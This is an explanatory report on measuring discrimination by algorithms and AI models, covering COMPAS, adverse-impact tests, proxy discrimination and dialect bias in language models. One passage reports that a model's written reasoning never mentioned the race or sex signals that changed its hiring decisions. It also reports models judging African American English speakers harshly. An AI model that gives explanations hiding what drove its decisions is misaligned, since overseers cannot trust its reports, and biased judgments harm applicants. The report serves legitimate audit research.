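The incompatibility result became well known through a dispute about criminal justice. COMPAS, a tool made by the company Northpointe, scores a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their criminal records over the next two years. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. Among those who did, Black defendants were about half as likely as white defendants to have been rated low-risk. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants.

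Here a "positive" is a high-risk rating, so a false positive harms the defendant. In hiring, a positive is a selection, so a false negative harms the applicant.

Northpointe replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups, meaning that precision was equal. Flores and colleagues, academic critics of the investigation, found that the scores were calibrated. Chouldechova then examined the records of 6,150 defendants and found that both sides had described the data correctly. COMPAS was approximately calibrated and had equal precision at cut-offs of 4 or higher, but its error rates were unequal at every cut-off. The recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With those base rates, the identity implies that if precision and TPR are equal, the FPR is about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The actual gap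 was wider, partly because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of reoffenders among Black defendants than among white defendants.

Some critics thought ProPublica's cut-off of 4 was too low and 7 would be more suitable, but the imbalance remained at 7. Differences in criminal history did not fully explain it either. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. Adjusting for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge reduced this ratio to 1.7.

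These errors matter if courts act on the ratings. Chouldechova considers a simple policy that gives high-risk defendants the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among people who do not reoffend, the groups' average penalties differ by the gap between maximum and minimum, multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. With a range of 0 to 12 months and a 20-percentage-point difference in false positive rates, Black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve 2.4 months more on average.

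Equalising the false positive rates while keeping precision for both groups at 59%, the level for white defendants, would have meant failing to flag about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffended. Letting precision differ slightly between the groups made far more combinations of error rates possible.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan independently proved a related result for scores. When two groups reoffend at different rates, a calibrated score generally cannot have equal averages across the groups both for people who reoffend and for people who do not.

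Mathematics does not determine which measure should take priority. According to *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022), precision tends to matter more to the decision-maker, who acts on the rating, while error rates tend to matter more to the people affected. In hiring, a manager wants to know how many of the shortlisted candidates can do the job. An applicant deciding whether to train for the job has more reason to care about a qualified applicant's chance of being selected by the tool.

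### How large a gap matters

US enforcement agencies have long used the four-fifths rule, from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, to decide which gaps deserve attention. The employer's tool fails the rule because its ratio of 0.76 is below 0.8. But a ratio above or below 0.8 does not determine whether a tool is lawful. As Gerchick and colleagues note, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb".

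A significance test addresses a separate issue, which is whether chance could easily have produced the gap. The usual test for selection rates s₁ and s₂ in groups of n₁ and n₂ people is:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[ŝ(1 − ŝ)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here ŝ is the selection rate for both groups combined. If the groups had the same underlying chance of selection, z would fall outside −1.96 to 1.96 only about 5% of the time. Auditors usually call a result outside that range statistically significant. For groups A and B, z is 5.4, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

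The rule and the test can disagree:

| Selected from the first group | Selected from the second group | Impact ratio | z | Four-fifths rule | Significance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.60 | 0.9 | Fails | Not significant |
| 25 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 0.60 | 2.0 | Fails | Significant |
| 5,000 of 10,000 | 4,800 of 10,000 | 0.96 | 2.8 | Passes | Significant |

With ten people in each group, changing one decision in each would make the selection rates equal. Under Fisher's exact test, which suits small numbers better than the z formula, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 65% of the time. With 10,000 people in each group, the test detects a gap of only two percentage points. A regulator might reasonably ignore a difference that small, although it amounts to 200 people.

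The impact ratio also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. If an employer hires 2% of one group and 1% of another, the ratio of hiring rates is 0.5, but the ratio of rejection rates (98% and 99%) is 0.99. The four-fifths rule uses the favourable outcome, so it is strict for very selective jobs and lenient where nearly everyone passes.

The guidelines behind the rule are among those the Office of Legal Counsel considers unconstitutional. The National Law Review described an EEOC plan to rescind the guidelines' interpretive provisions in November 2026, effective January 2027, but the agency had not yet issued a final rule. The EEOC said the change would not affect how other agencies use the guidelines.

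### Small groups, intersections and many comparisons

Auditors can get larger samples by combining jobs, but this may hide disparities. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that had used pymetrics, a vendor whose models recommend or reject applicants based on how they play online games. Across all jobs, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule.

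The researchers then examined each position separately. They counted adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 136 (17.6%) met both conditions. These cases did not show in the average because other positions had smaller gaps or none. Bommasani and colleagues compare this to a vendor that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses, but could still select men and women at equal rates overall.

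Combining groups can hide a gap in the same way. Suppose 100 people from each of four groups apply, and the tool selects 50 white men, 60 white women, 60 Black men and 40 Black women. The selection rate is 55% for men and 50% for women, and also 55% for white applicants and 50% for Black applicants. Both comparisons give a ratio of 0.91. But Black women's rate is two-thirds of the rate for white women or Black men, and that difference is statistically significant (z = 2.8).

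If each of the four groups had only ten people and the rates stayed the same, z would be 0.9. Looking at intersections can reveal some disparities, but it also divides applicants into groups that may be too small to test. Bommasani and colleagues left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race. This avoids drawing conclusions from very few people, but a disparity in a small workplace may never appear in the results. Combining several years of data for the same job can help if the tool has not changed.

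Testing many groups or jobs creates the opposite problem, false alarms. An auditor who makes 20 independent comparisons of an even-handed tool has about a 64% chance of at least one significant result, since 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64. A common remedy is the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, in which the auditor ranks the results from least to most compatible with chance. With 100 tests, the threshold for significance is 0.0005 for the top result, 0.001 for the next, and so on up to 0.05. The auditor finds the lowest-ranked result that meets its threshold and reports it along with everything ranked above it. This limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported results to 5%.

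The correction reduced the share of pymetrics positions with adverse impact against Black applicants from 17.6% to 10.6%. For Hispanic applicants, the share fell from 6.1% to 0.8%, so most of those findings were too weak to remain after the correction. But a correction also removes some real disparities. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the uncorrected results may be just as relevant to enforcement, because the EEOC can choose which employers to investigate. The corrected results seem better for estimating how common disparities are, while the uncorrected results seem more useful for deciding where to look more closely.

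### Which measure fits which legal claim

Selection rates best suit claims of indirect discrimination, because such a claim is about a rule that excludes more of one group. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) explains that employers often respond with a measure of how well the tool serves their business goal, and that any alternative then has to do well on both.

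Precision and calibration are more useful for judging the employer's justification. If people with the same score perform equally well in both groups, the score does not understate one group's ability. But calibration does not prove that a practice is fair. A lender could score everyone by the average repayment rate in their postcode. If all ethnic groups within each postcode repay at the same rate, the score is calibrated, but the lender would still refuse many reliable borrowers in poor areas whom it could have identified from their incomes.

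A qualified person whom a hiring tool rejects can complain that the tool made a mistake, and error rates measure how often it makes such mistakes in each group. US and British discrimination law do not require equal error rates as such, but a large difference can weaken the employer's justification for using the tool. If the tool rejects a much larger share of qualified candidates in one group than in another, the employer will find it harder to argue that it measures ability.

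None of the four measures can prove direct discrimination by itself, but they can support a claim of it. A paired test is better evidence. According to an article in the National Law Review, adverse-impact analysis is a method for comparing outcomes, not a legal theory, and data can also help to prove intentional discrimination. An organisation therefore still has a reason to measure disparities where liability for unintended ones has been abolished.

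The law also limits what an organisation can do about a gap between groups. Chouldechova notes that using a different cut-off for each group could equalise their error rates. Title VII forbids US employers from using different cut-off scores on employment tests by race or sex, so they generally must look for a better tool that applies one standard to everyone.

Lenders choose their own measures. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and others involved in US fair-lending compliance. Interviewees said regulators had never specified which tests to use. Some institutions calculated impact ratios, and others compared average scores in units of standard deviation. Institutions mostly tested for race and sex, although the law covers more characteristics, because regulators seemed satisfied with that.

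### The search for a less discriminatory model

A developer who trains many versions of a model can look for a less discriminatory alternative among them, because versions that are equally accurate overall often make different mistakes.

The employer's current tool makes the right decision about 1,600 of the 2,000 applicants. A retrained version might be right about just as many while selecting 390 qualified and 90 unqualified people from group A, and 250 qualified and 150 unqualified people from group B. Its selection rates would be 48% and 40%, which would raise the impact ratio from 0.76 to 0.83. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) describes the argument that if many equally accurate models exist, a company cannot justify a disparity merely by showing that its own model is accurate, so it should search for a fairer model before deploying one.

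Among Black and colleagues' interviewees, most of those who discussed how lenders try to reduce a model's disparity described removing one input at a time, retraining the model and checking whether the gap shrinks. A few institutions train thousands of candidates and choose the one with the smallest disparity among those whose performance is within 1% or 2% of the best. Other modelling teams refuse any loss of performance. One interviewee objected that companies let a model's performance decline by 2.5% or 5% over time before they retrain it, but will not accept a similar loss to reduce a disparity.

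Separating teams also makes the search less effective. Many lenders do not let their model developers see data on race, or even the results of the disparity tests, for fear of direct discrimination. Developers may then learn that they have to change a model but not what is wrong with it.

Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) show in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* why a court cannot compare models by their past results alone. Someone could write a rule that selects exactly the qualified people in the company's original data, plus everyone who applied after the tool's launch. The rule would be perfectly accurate on the first group and have no disparity on the second, but no employer could use it. The researchers therefore count a model as an alternative only if it can reasonably be expected to be at least as accurate on future applicants and to have a significantly smaller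 disparity.

They also calculated when a model with no disparity could be as useful as the existing one. If usefulness is TPR minus FPR, the employer's tool scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A perfect tool would score 1 by selecting only the 500 qualified people in group A and the 300 in group B. To equalise the selection rates, it could also select 200 unqualified people from group B, a sixth of all unqualified applicants, and still score 0.83. So a tool with equal selection rates could in principle be more useful than the current one. The employer may not be able to build such a tool, because it does not know in advance who is qualified, but it cannot argue that different base rates make its disparity unavoidable.

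Finding the least discriminatory model is computationally intractable in general. But Laufer and colleagues proved that a developer who knew the full distribution of applicants could efficiently find a model very close to it. They also tried a simple search on real data, choosing the model with the smallest disparity from 100 retrained versions. On an income dataset, the search reduced the gap in selection rates on new data by about 1 percentage point for one type of model, without making it less useful, and by 4.5 points for another. On a smaller credit dataset, which had little initial disparity, they found no significant improvement.

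For the first type of model, the version chosen had the smallest gap on new data only 37% of the time. A company that searches in good faith will therefore often reject a model that later proves fairer, so having rejected one is weak evidence of wrongdoing.

Another objection is that a search could go on forever. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stopping rule. After each new model, the developer calculates an upper limit on the expected benefit of training one more. This depends on how likely the next model is to beat the best so far, and by how much. The search can end when the limit falls below a threshold based on the cost of training and the value of a smaller disparity. The developer can then give a court or regulator evidence that further retraining would probably have achieved little.

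In experiments by Hays and colleagues on income, employment and mortgage data, disparity often varied by about 20% between models, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5%. After about 60 models, each additional one reduced the disparity by only hundredths of a percent on average. The stopping rule was cautious and often required tens of models more than necessary. But the experiments used samples of only 3,000 people, and Hays and colleagues expect less variation between models trained on the much larger datasets that lenders have. The rule also covers only one way of producing models, so a company that stops after 60 retrained versions may have missed a better set of inputs.

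In a Title VII case, the claimant has to prove that a less discriminatory alternative exists, usually without access to the model or the money to train a comparable one. Cen and colleagues derived a formula for how the best achievable combinations of accuracy and disparity change with the size of the model and its training data. A claimant could train as few as seven small models, fit the formula to them, and estimate whether a large model could have been fairer without losing accuracy. The company would still have to hand over test data, a small sample of its training data and basic facts about the model. The researchers tested the formula only on synthetic data, so it is not clear that a court would accept such an estimate.

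### When the recorded outcomes are biased

All the measures except the selection rate require a record of who is qualified, and discrimination may have affected that record. Suppose that 400 people in group B are qualified, but biased managers recognised only 300 of them. According to the record, the tool selects 80% of the qualified people in both groups. The other 100 are recorded as unqualified, and the tool selects only 20 of them. It therefore selects 260 of the 400 qualified people in group B, or 65%, compared with 80% in group A. An audit based on the record would show equal error rates, although the tool misses a larger share of the qualified people in group B.

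The COMPAS data have a similar weakness, because they record only offences that the police learned of. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police in the US solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If the police catch offenders from one group more often, both the base rates and the error rates are wrong. Lenders also have incomplete data, because they never learn whether the people they refused would have repaid.

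Past discrimination can become a justification for a new disparity. One institution in the study by Black and colleagues compared its model's predictions with each group's historic default rate. If the model did not make the historic gap worse, the institution considered the risk of discrimination low. But worse loan terms may have caused some of those defaults. The search for a less discriminatory model has the same problem, because a model that recognises people whom managers underrated will look less accurate when the developer checks it against the managers' ratings.

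An auditor can choose an outcome that is harder to distort, such as the result of an anonymously marked exam instead of a manager's rating. Claimants can also challenge an employer's choice of outcome in court, as Laufer and colleagues note. If no better record exists, the auditor can calculate how wrong the current one would have to be to change the conclusion. Assuming group A's record is correct, 200 of the 700 people recorded as unqualified in group B would have to be qualified for the two groups' base rates to be equal. The auditor can then check a sample of those 700 to see whether an error that large is plausible.

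Relying only on selection rates avoids the biased record, but it attributes the whole gap to the tool, even if some of the gap reflects real differences in training or experience. Giving up on data does not remove the problem either, since people also make biased decisions. Chouldechova cites a large body of research in which statistical tools predicted more accurately than professionals did.

A more direct remedy for lenders is to approve a small random sample of the applicants they would normally refuse and record how many repay. They will probably lose money on some of those loans, but they will learn whether their cut-off excludes reliable borrowers from one group more than another.

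## Why is it not enough to remove the characteristic from the data?

A company that wants to avoid discriminating by race or sex can delete that column before it trains a model. Computer scientists call this "fairness through unawareness". This approach stops the model from using the characteristic directly, but the remaining columns often contain enough information to reconstruct it. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) uses the term "redundant encodings" for data that indirectly reveal who belongs to a protected group. One of its examples is a 2009 study which found that people's Facebook friendships revealed their sexual orientation.

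### How a model recovers a characteristic it was never given

Suppose that 80% of group A and 20% of group B live in one district. If an employer selects everyone from that district and no one else, the impact ratio is 0.25 (20% divided by 80%), even though the employer doesn't know anyone's group.

A model can learn a similar rule without anyone writing it. Suppose an employer trains a model on managers' past ratings, and the managers rated 60% of group A and 40% of group B as good, a difference due only to group. Group A makes up four-fifths of the district's residents and one-fifth of people outside it, so 56% of residents have good ratings (0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40%), compared with 44% of non-residents. Within each group, living in the district makes no difference to the ratings. But a model trained without data on group will still give residents higher scores, because the 12-point gap makes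 where people live useful for predicting their ratings.

Few single features reveal as much as this district, but a model can combine weaker ones. For example, three clues in a CV, such as a hobby, a first job and a turn of phrase, might each indicate the right group for 70% of people, with errors that are unrelated to one another within each group. All three clues are then right for 34.3% of people (0.7³) and exactly two for 44.1% (3 × 0.7² × 0.3), so a majority vote identifies the group of 78% of people. With five such clues, it identifies the group of 84%. If an employer selected everyone whom the clues place in group A, the impact ratio would be 0.43 with one clue, 0.28 with three and 0.19 with five.

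Real clues usually overlap, which makes combining them less effective. If the three clues always agreed, the vote would be right for only 70% of people. But a model may have hundreds of clues and can give more weight to the stronger ones. It gives each clue whatever weight helps to predict the ratings. If the ratings depend on the group, the total score will too, without the model having to work out anyone's group as a separate step.

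The best-known case is a recruiting tool that Amazon began to build in 2014. Reuters reported in 2018 that the company had trained it on ten years of CVs, most of them from men. The tool marked down graduates of two women's colleges and CVs that contained the word "women's", as in the name of a women's chess club. Engineers made the tool neutral to those terms, but they could not rule out that it would sort candidates by sex in other ways, and Amazon gave up the project. The company said its recruiters had never used the tool to evaluate candidates.

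The engineers' worry matches an argument that the legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz (2020) make in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*. They argue that if a characteristic helps to predict the outcome and no permitted data capture the same information more directly, a model without access to the characteristic will use substitutes for it. Removing the obvious substitutes, such as postcodes, leads the model to use less obvious ones.

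### What counts as proxy discrimination

Researchers do not agree on a definition of proxy discrimination. The main definitions differ on whether using a feature counts as proxy discrimination when it both reveals the group and predicts the outcome, as many useful features do.

The district in the example above is one such feature. For comparison, suppose 60% of group A and 30% of group B hold a professional certificate. In both groups, 80% of holders do the job well, compared with 40% of people without the certificate. Two-thirds of holders belong to group A, so the certificate is correlated with group membership, but it also predicts performance equally well within each group.

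Prince and Schwarcz define proxy discrimination as a practice that disadvantages a protected group and is useful at least partly because of that disadvantage. An auditor can check for this by adding the characteristic to the model. With the characteristic included, the district no longer helps to predict ratings, so it was useful only as a proxy for the group. The certificate still separates good performers from poor ones by 40 percentage points, so it is not a proxy in this sense. The employer may still have to justify using it, because selecting only certificate holders gives an impact ratio of 0.5.

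The same feature can be a proxy for one characteristic and not for another. Prince and Schwarcz imagine a life insurer that charges members of a Facebook group more because membership predicts claims in its model. The group campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA variants, which are linked to certain cancers. Members are more likely to have a family history of these cancers, which is probably why membership predicts claims, so the insurer is using a proxy for genetic information. Its Black customers also pay more on average, but membership is not a proxy for race, because it would probably predict claims just as well in a model that controlled for race. The insurer can do all this without intending to or knowing it.

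*Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) also links a variable's "proxy power" to what it contributes to prediction. A variable can be highly correlated with sex but have no proxy power if it adds nothing to what the model already predicts from other data.

*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) proposes defining a proxy as a step in the model's calculation that is both strongly associated with the characteristic and able to change the result. A person then decides whether that use is acceptable, for example because the business needs it. The paper's measure of association runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the step predicts the group and the group also predicts the step. The district scores 0.16 on this measure and the certificate 0.03, so whether either counts as a proxy depends on the threshold the auditor chooses.

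The definition requires prediction to work in both directions so that it does not count every use of data that predicts race as proxy use. A full postcode may predict race very well, but a bank might use it only to tell suburbs from city centres. If suburbs are no more white than other areas, the bank is not using race, and the definition does not count this as proxy use.

Datta and colleagues also show why outcomes alone can mislead. In one of their examples, a bank uses postcodes to separate white applicants from Black ones, but hides this by also offering loans to people with little interest in them. If half of each group is keen on a loan, the bank could approve the keen applicants from white areas and the reluctant ones from Black areas. Approval rates would be equal, but most of the Black applicants offered loans would turn them down. An auditor who could read the model would find the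 step that sorts applicants by postcode. The researchers proved that no definition based only on a model's inputs and outputs can meet four plausible conditions at once, so their own definition requires access to the model's code.

A third family of definitions relies on cause and effect. Under *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), a decision is fair to someone if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group. For a person with features x in group a, and any other group a′:

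P(decision if the group had been a | x, a) = P(decision if the group had been a′ | x, a)

This comparison is more demanding than a paired test, which changes only the name on a CV. If the applicant had belonged to the other group, she might have gone to a different school and never obtained the certificate. To work out these changes, the auditor needs a causal model, a diagram of which factors influence which others. *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* (2022) describes a simple way to satisfy the definition, which is to use only features that group membership does not influence, even indirectly. The certificate fails that condition if belonging to group B makes it harder to obtain, even though it predicts performance equally well in both groups.

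| Definition | District | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Prince and Schwarcz | Proxy discrimination | Not proxy discrimination |
| Datta and colleagues | Possible proxy if the threshold is 0.16 or lower | Possible proxy only if the threshold is 0.03 or lower |
| Counterfactual fairness | Generally unfair if the group affects where people live | Generally unfair if the group affects who obtains one |

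*The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) criticises counterfactual fairness for assuming that a person's other properties stay the same when the group changes. It is hard to say what a person would have been like if they had been born a different race. Two auditors who draw different causal diagrams can also reach opposite conclusions from the same data. Some causal definitions avoid part of this problem by comparing groups instead of individuals. *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022) lists several, including "no unresolved discrimination", which lets the auditor accept differences that arise through a factor considered legitimate. The auditor still has to decide whether the certificate is a legitimate factor, much as the human judge does under Datta and colleagues' definition.

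For legal purposes, Prince and Schwarcz's definition seems the most useful of the three, because it separates features that carry their own information from those that only indicate group membership. The definition does not depend on intention, so it differs from the legal test in US credit rules, which now cover a proxy only if the lender intended it.

### Predicting the characteristic from the inputs

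An auditor can look for proxies by training a second model to predict a person's group from the first model's inputs. If its predictions are much better than chance, the inputs reveal the group. The auditor needs a sample of people whose group is known.

Being able to predict a protected characteristic from a model's inputs does not prove that the model uses that information. As Datta and colleagues note, one can expect to predict any protected characteristic given enough inputs, so banning inputs that reveal one would rule out most models.

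A negative result can also be wrong, because common measures of association average over the whole population. Sharma (2026), who works at the lender Upstart, shows this with simulated data in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*. In one simulation, 20% of people belonged to the protected group, but in one narrow range of a feature, containing a tenth of the records, about 86% did. The correlation between the feature and the group was only 0.02. A standard measure of how well the feature ranks people by group came to 0.52, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A complex model could still single out that tenth and treat it differently.

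Sharma proposes looking for the most revealing value or range of each feature instead of averaging. The threshold depends on the size of the group, because a fixed one would miss proxies for small groups. If π is the group's share of the population and B is the required strength of evidence, an auditor flags a feature when the group's share among people with some value reaches:

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

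With B = 19, the threshold is 95% for a group that makes up half the population and 37% for a group that makes up 3%. On a well-known census dataset, the test flagged China, India and Vietnam as countries of origin that reveal a person to be Asian or a Pacific Islander. Mutual information, a common measure of association, ranked the United States above all three.

The test examines one feature at a time, so it can miss combinations. With two equally large groups and B = 3, the threshold is 75%, so the three clues, which are each right 70% of the time, all pass. But a person for whom all three clues point to group A has a 93% probability of belonging to it. Testing every combination is impractical, since 100 features form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three.

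### Removing or altering features

An auditor can also test whether a model uses a suspected proxy. One method, which lenders use, is to remove the feature and retrain the model. If the gap between groups does not shrink, the feature may have been harmless, or other features may have taken its place. A model that loses two of five clues to people's group can still identify the group correctly for 78% of people from the other three.

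Altering a feature without retraining avoids this problem because the model cannot adapt. However, it understates the importance of clues that the model uses together. In a majority vote of five clues, changing one alters the result only if the other four are evenly split, which happens for 26% of people. The auditor might conclude that each clue matters little, even though the five together determine the decision. Altered records can also describe impossible people, such as a 25-year-old with 30 years of experience, and the model's response to them may be a poor guide to how it treats real applicants.

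An auditor can test a language model by changing the wording of a text while keeping its meaning. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues did this in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), using tweets in African American English and their translations into standard American English. One tweet began "I be so happy", and its translation began "I am so happy". The researchers asked 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, to judge the person who wrote each text, without mentioning race.

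The models associated the dialect with adjectives such as "ignorant" and "lazy". These associations were more negative than any human stereotypes of African Americans recorded in experiments since 1933. The models matched the dialect's speakers with less prestigious jobs, and in hypothetical murder trials they chose the death penalty more often for defendants who used it. When the researchers asked directly about African Americans, the models' answers were much more positive. Training on human feedback, which developers use partly to reduce racist output, widened this difference. The researchers also tested the models on other dialects and on texts with errors, and concluded that a general bias against non-standard English could not adequately explain the findings.

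Later studies have found similar bias in newer models. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5, on 15 short self-introductions in both versions. Every model judged the writer hireable less often when the text was in African American English, by 31 percentage points on average. Names associated with Black people, however, raised the share of writers judged hireable by 3 points. An audit that changed only the names would therefore have suggested that the models slightly favoured Black applicants.

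The gap for typical job applications may be smaller than 31 points, because Törnberg wrote dialect features into the texts systematically, and Hofmann and colleagues had found that texts with more such features led to stronger stereotypes. Applicants may also write more formally than they speak. Results also depend on what the models are asked. *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026), a small test of three models on 15 pairs of sentences, found that yes-or-no decisions about jobs hardly differed between dialects. But the models, especially two of them, inferred from African American English that the writer had little formal education or came from a working-class background.

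Testing one text at a time can understate the problem for tools that rank candidates. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets for traits such as intelligence and politeness. The gap between dialects was generally larger when a model saw both versions together than when it rated them separately. For one model, DeepSeek-V3, the average effect was 52% larger. Naming the dialects in the side-by-side comparison widened the gap further for two of the models. The researchers present this last finding as contrary to Hofmann and colleagues' results, but Hofmann and colleagues asked about African Americans in general, while Kondapally and colleagues labelled the dialect of a particular text.

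Kondapally and colleagues then tried to remove the bias from one model by training it to give both versions of a tweet the score it had given the standard English one. When the model rated tweets separately, the bias shrank for about half of the traits and grew for several others. Results were also mixed when the model compared tweets side by side.

Rewriting a text can introduce unintended differences. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) used two models to rewrite consumer complaints so that the writers seemed to have different combinations of age, area, education and social class, 36 in all. The models were instructed to preserve every fact. If a model still makes a complaint vaguer when it imitates someone with less education, a different decision may reflect the vagueness rather than the writer's apparent education. An auditor who uses this method should therefore have people check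 a sample of the rewritten texts.

### Comparing people with the same qualifications

Another approach is to compare groups only among people who are alike in legitimate respects, such as whether they hold a certificate. If a tool selects the same share of certificate holders from both groups, and the same share of people without certificates, then differences in who holds a certificate account for the whole gap in selection rates. Statisticians call this kind of comparison conditioning on the certificate.

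The result depends on which factors the auditor counts as legitimate. Leaving out a relevant qualification can make a fair tool look biased. Including a factor that discrimination has already affected, such as prejudiced managers' ratings, can hide a tool's bias.

A well-known example is an algorithm, studied by Obermeyer and colleagues (2019), that US health systems used to choose patients for programmes offering extra care to people with complex needs. The algorithm did not use race. It predicted each patient's future medical costs, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. But Black patients had less access to care and so cost less than equally sick white patients. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explains that Black patients were therefore less likely to enter the programmes than white patients with the same medical need.

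The tool predicted costs equally well for both groups, according to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*. An auditor who compared patients with the same costs would have found no disparity. It appeared only when the researchers compared equally ill patients. Deleting inputs would not have solved the problem, because the developers had chosen the wrong outcome to predict.

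*Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* cites a finding by Obermeyer and colleagues that replacing costs with a better measure of need would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. They studied one algorithm at one academic medical centre, so the effect may be larger or smaller elsewhere. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, they later developed a corrected version that was fairer and more accurate.

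Researchers have since revisited the case to study how developers could catch such a mistake earlier. One method, AEquity, compares how well a model can learn each possible outcome for each group. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that data from 1,024 patients, 3% of what was available, were enough for the method to identify whether total costs, avoidable costs or the number of active chronic conditions led to the least bias. The method still requires data that include a better outcome and each patient's race.

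*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines why the choice of inputs also matters when the outcome being predicted is flawed. Living close to a hospital, for example, might help a tool predict costs, because people who live nearby use more care, but it could make the tool worse at identifying who is ill. A developer who judged features only by how well they predicted costs would keep it.

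### Looking inside a language model

A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations, which change from layer to layer. Researchers can look for a characteristic in these numbers even when neither the text nor the model's answer mentions it.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added membership of a college's alumni group to anonymised CVs. Some CVs named Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, and others named Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly white. Models favoured candidates linked to the historically Black colleges. When names signalled race or sex, adding realistic details about the employer produced gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates, in favour of Black and female candidates. Instructing the models not to discriminate did not prevent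 this.

The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias either. The researchers examined 63 CVs for which one model, Claude Sonnet 4, changed its decision when the signal of race or sex changed. Its reasoning never mentioned either characteristic. An employer who checks a tool by reading its explanations could therefore miss the bias.

To find race in the activations, Karvonen and Marks averaged them over texts about Black people and over texts about white people. The difference between the averages gives a direction, u, along which the model's activations differ by race. They then moved every activation v to the midpoint b between the groups along that direction:

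v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

They did the same for sex. The remaining gaps were always below 2.5 percentage points and usually below 1. The directions came from artificial texts that named or described people, yet the edit also reduced the bias linked to colleges. This is good evidence that the models were treating the college partly as a sign of race, not only of prestige or location. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points, depending on the model.

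The edit requires access to the model's internal numbers, which an employer that rents a commercial model usually does not have. Karvonen and Marks tested only two racial groups and two sexes. They also note that an earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan removed only about half of the racial bias and worked poorly when the prompt's wording changed, so success in one setting may not carry over to another.

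A model's internal representations of people can differ between demographic groups even when its decisions do not. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) identified a direction in model activations that separates statements by experts from statements by novices, and measured how strongly three small models placed a user on the expert side. Adding only the user's race, sex or income changed this measure, although the complexity of the models' answers hardly varied with race or sex. When the researchers shifted activations along this direction in a hiring task, the share of candidates one model would hire rose from 50% to 75%, and it fell to 25% when they shifted them the other way. Without these shifts, hiring rates did not differ significantly between demographic groups.

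Such a difference is a reason to test further, but it is legally discrimination only if it leads to worse treatment. It can also be hard to interpret. In one of the three models, rejected candidates often scored higher for expertise than accepted ones, so the measure may not capture what that model relied on when hiring.

Internal measurements may be more useful for tracing where a bias comes from. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) compared models before and after the training that makes them follow instructions and conform to human preferences. In hiring decisions where the profile stated the characteristic, this training increased the advantage of women and Black candidates about fivefold and more than doubled the penalty for disabled candidates. In the final layer of one model, Olmo-3-32B, the training shifted the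 contribution of race and sex towards hiring and the contribution of disability away from it. In Olmo's public training data, the researchers found that examples calling for equal treatment mentioned disability less often than race or sex. This difference is consistent with the result but does not prove that it caused it.

Methods for checking how a model represents a characteristic find only what the researcher looks for. To check how a model represents age, for example, someone must first collect texts that differ by age. These methods may also miss a characteristic that the model encodes in a more complicated way than as a single direction.

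### Why deleting every correlated feature is a poor remedy

A cautious employer might delete every feature that correlates with the group, including the certificate. Predicting that only certificate holders will do well is correct for 69% of applicants. Without the certificate, the employer's best guess is that everyone will do well, which is correct for 58%. Members of group B who hold the certificate also lose their best evidence of ability.

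Deleting data can even create a proxy. Suppose that within each group, the certificate is equally common inside and outside the district. The district then adds nothing to the predictions of a model that uses the certificate. But if the employer deletes the certificate, the district begins to predict performance, because residents are more likely to belong to group A, whose members are more likely to hold the certificate. About 62% of residents do well, compared with 54% of other people. Without the certificate as evidence of skill, the model scores people by where they live.

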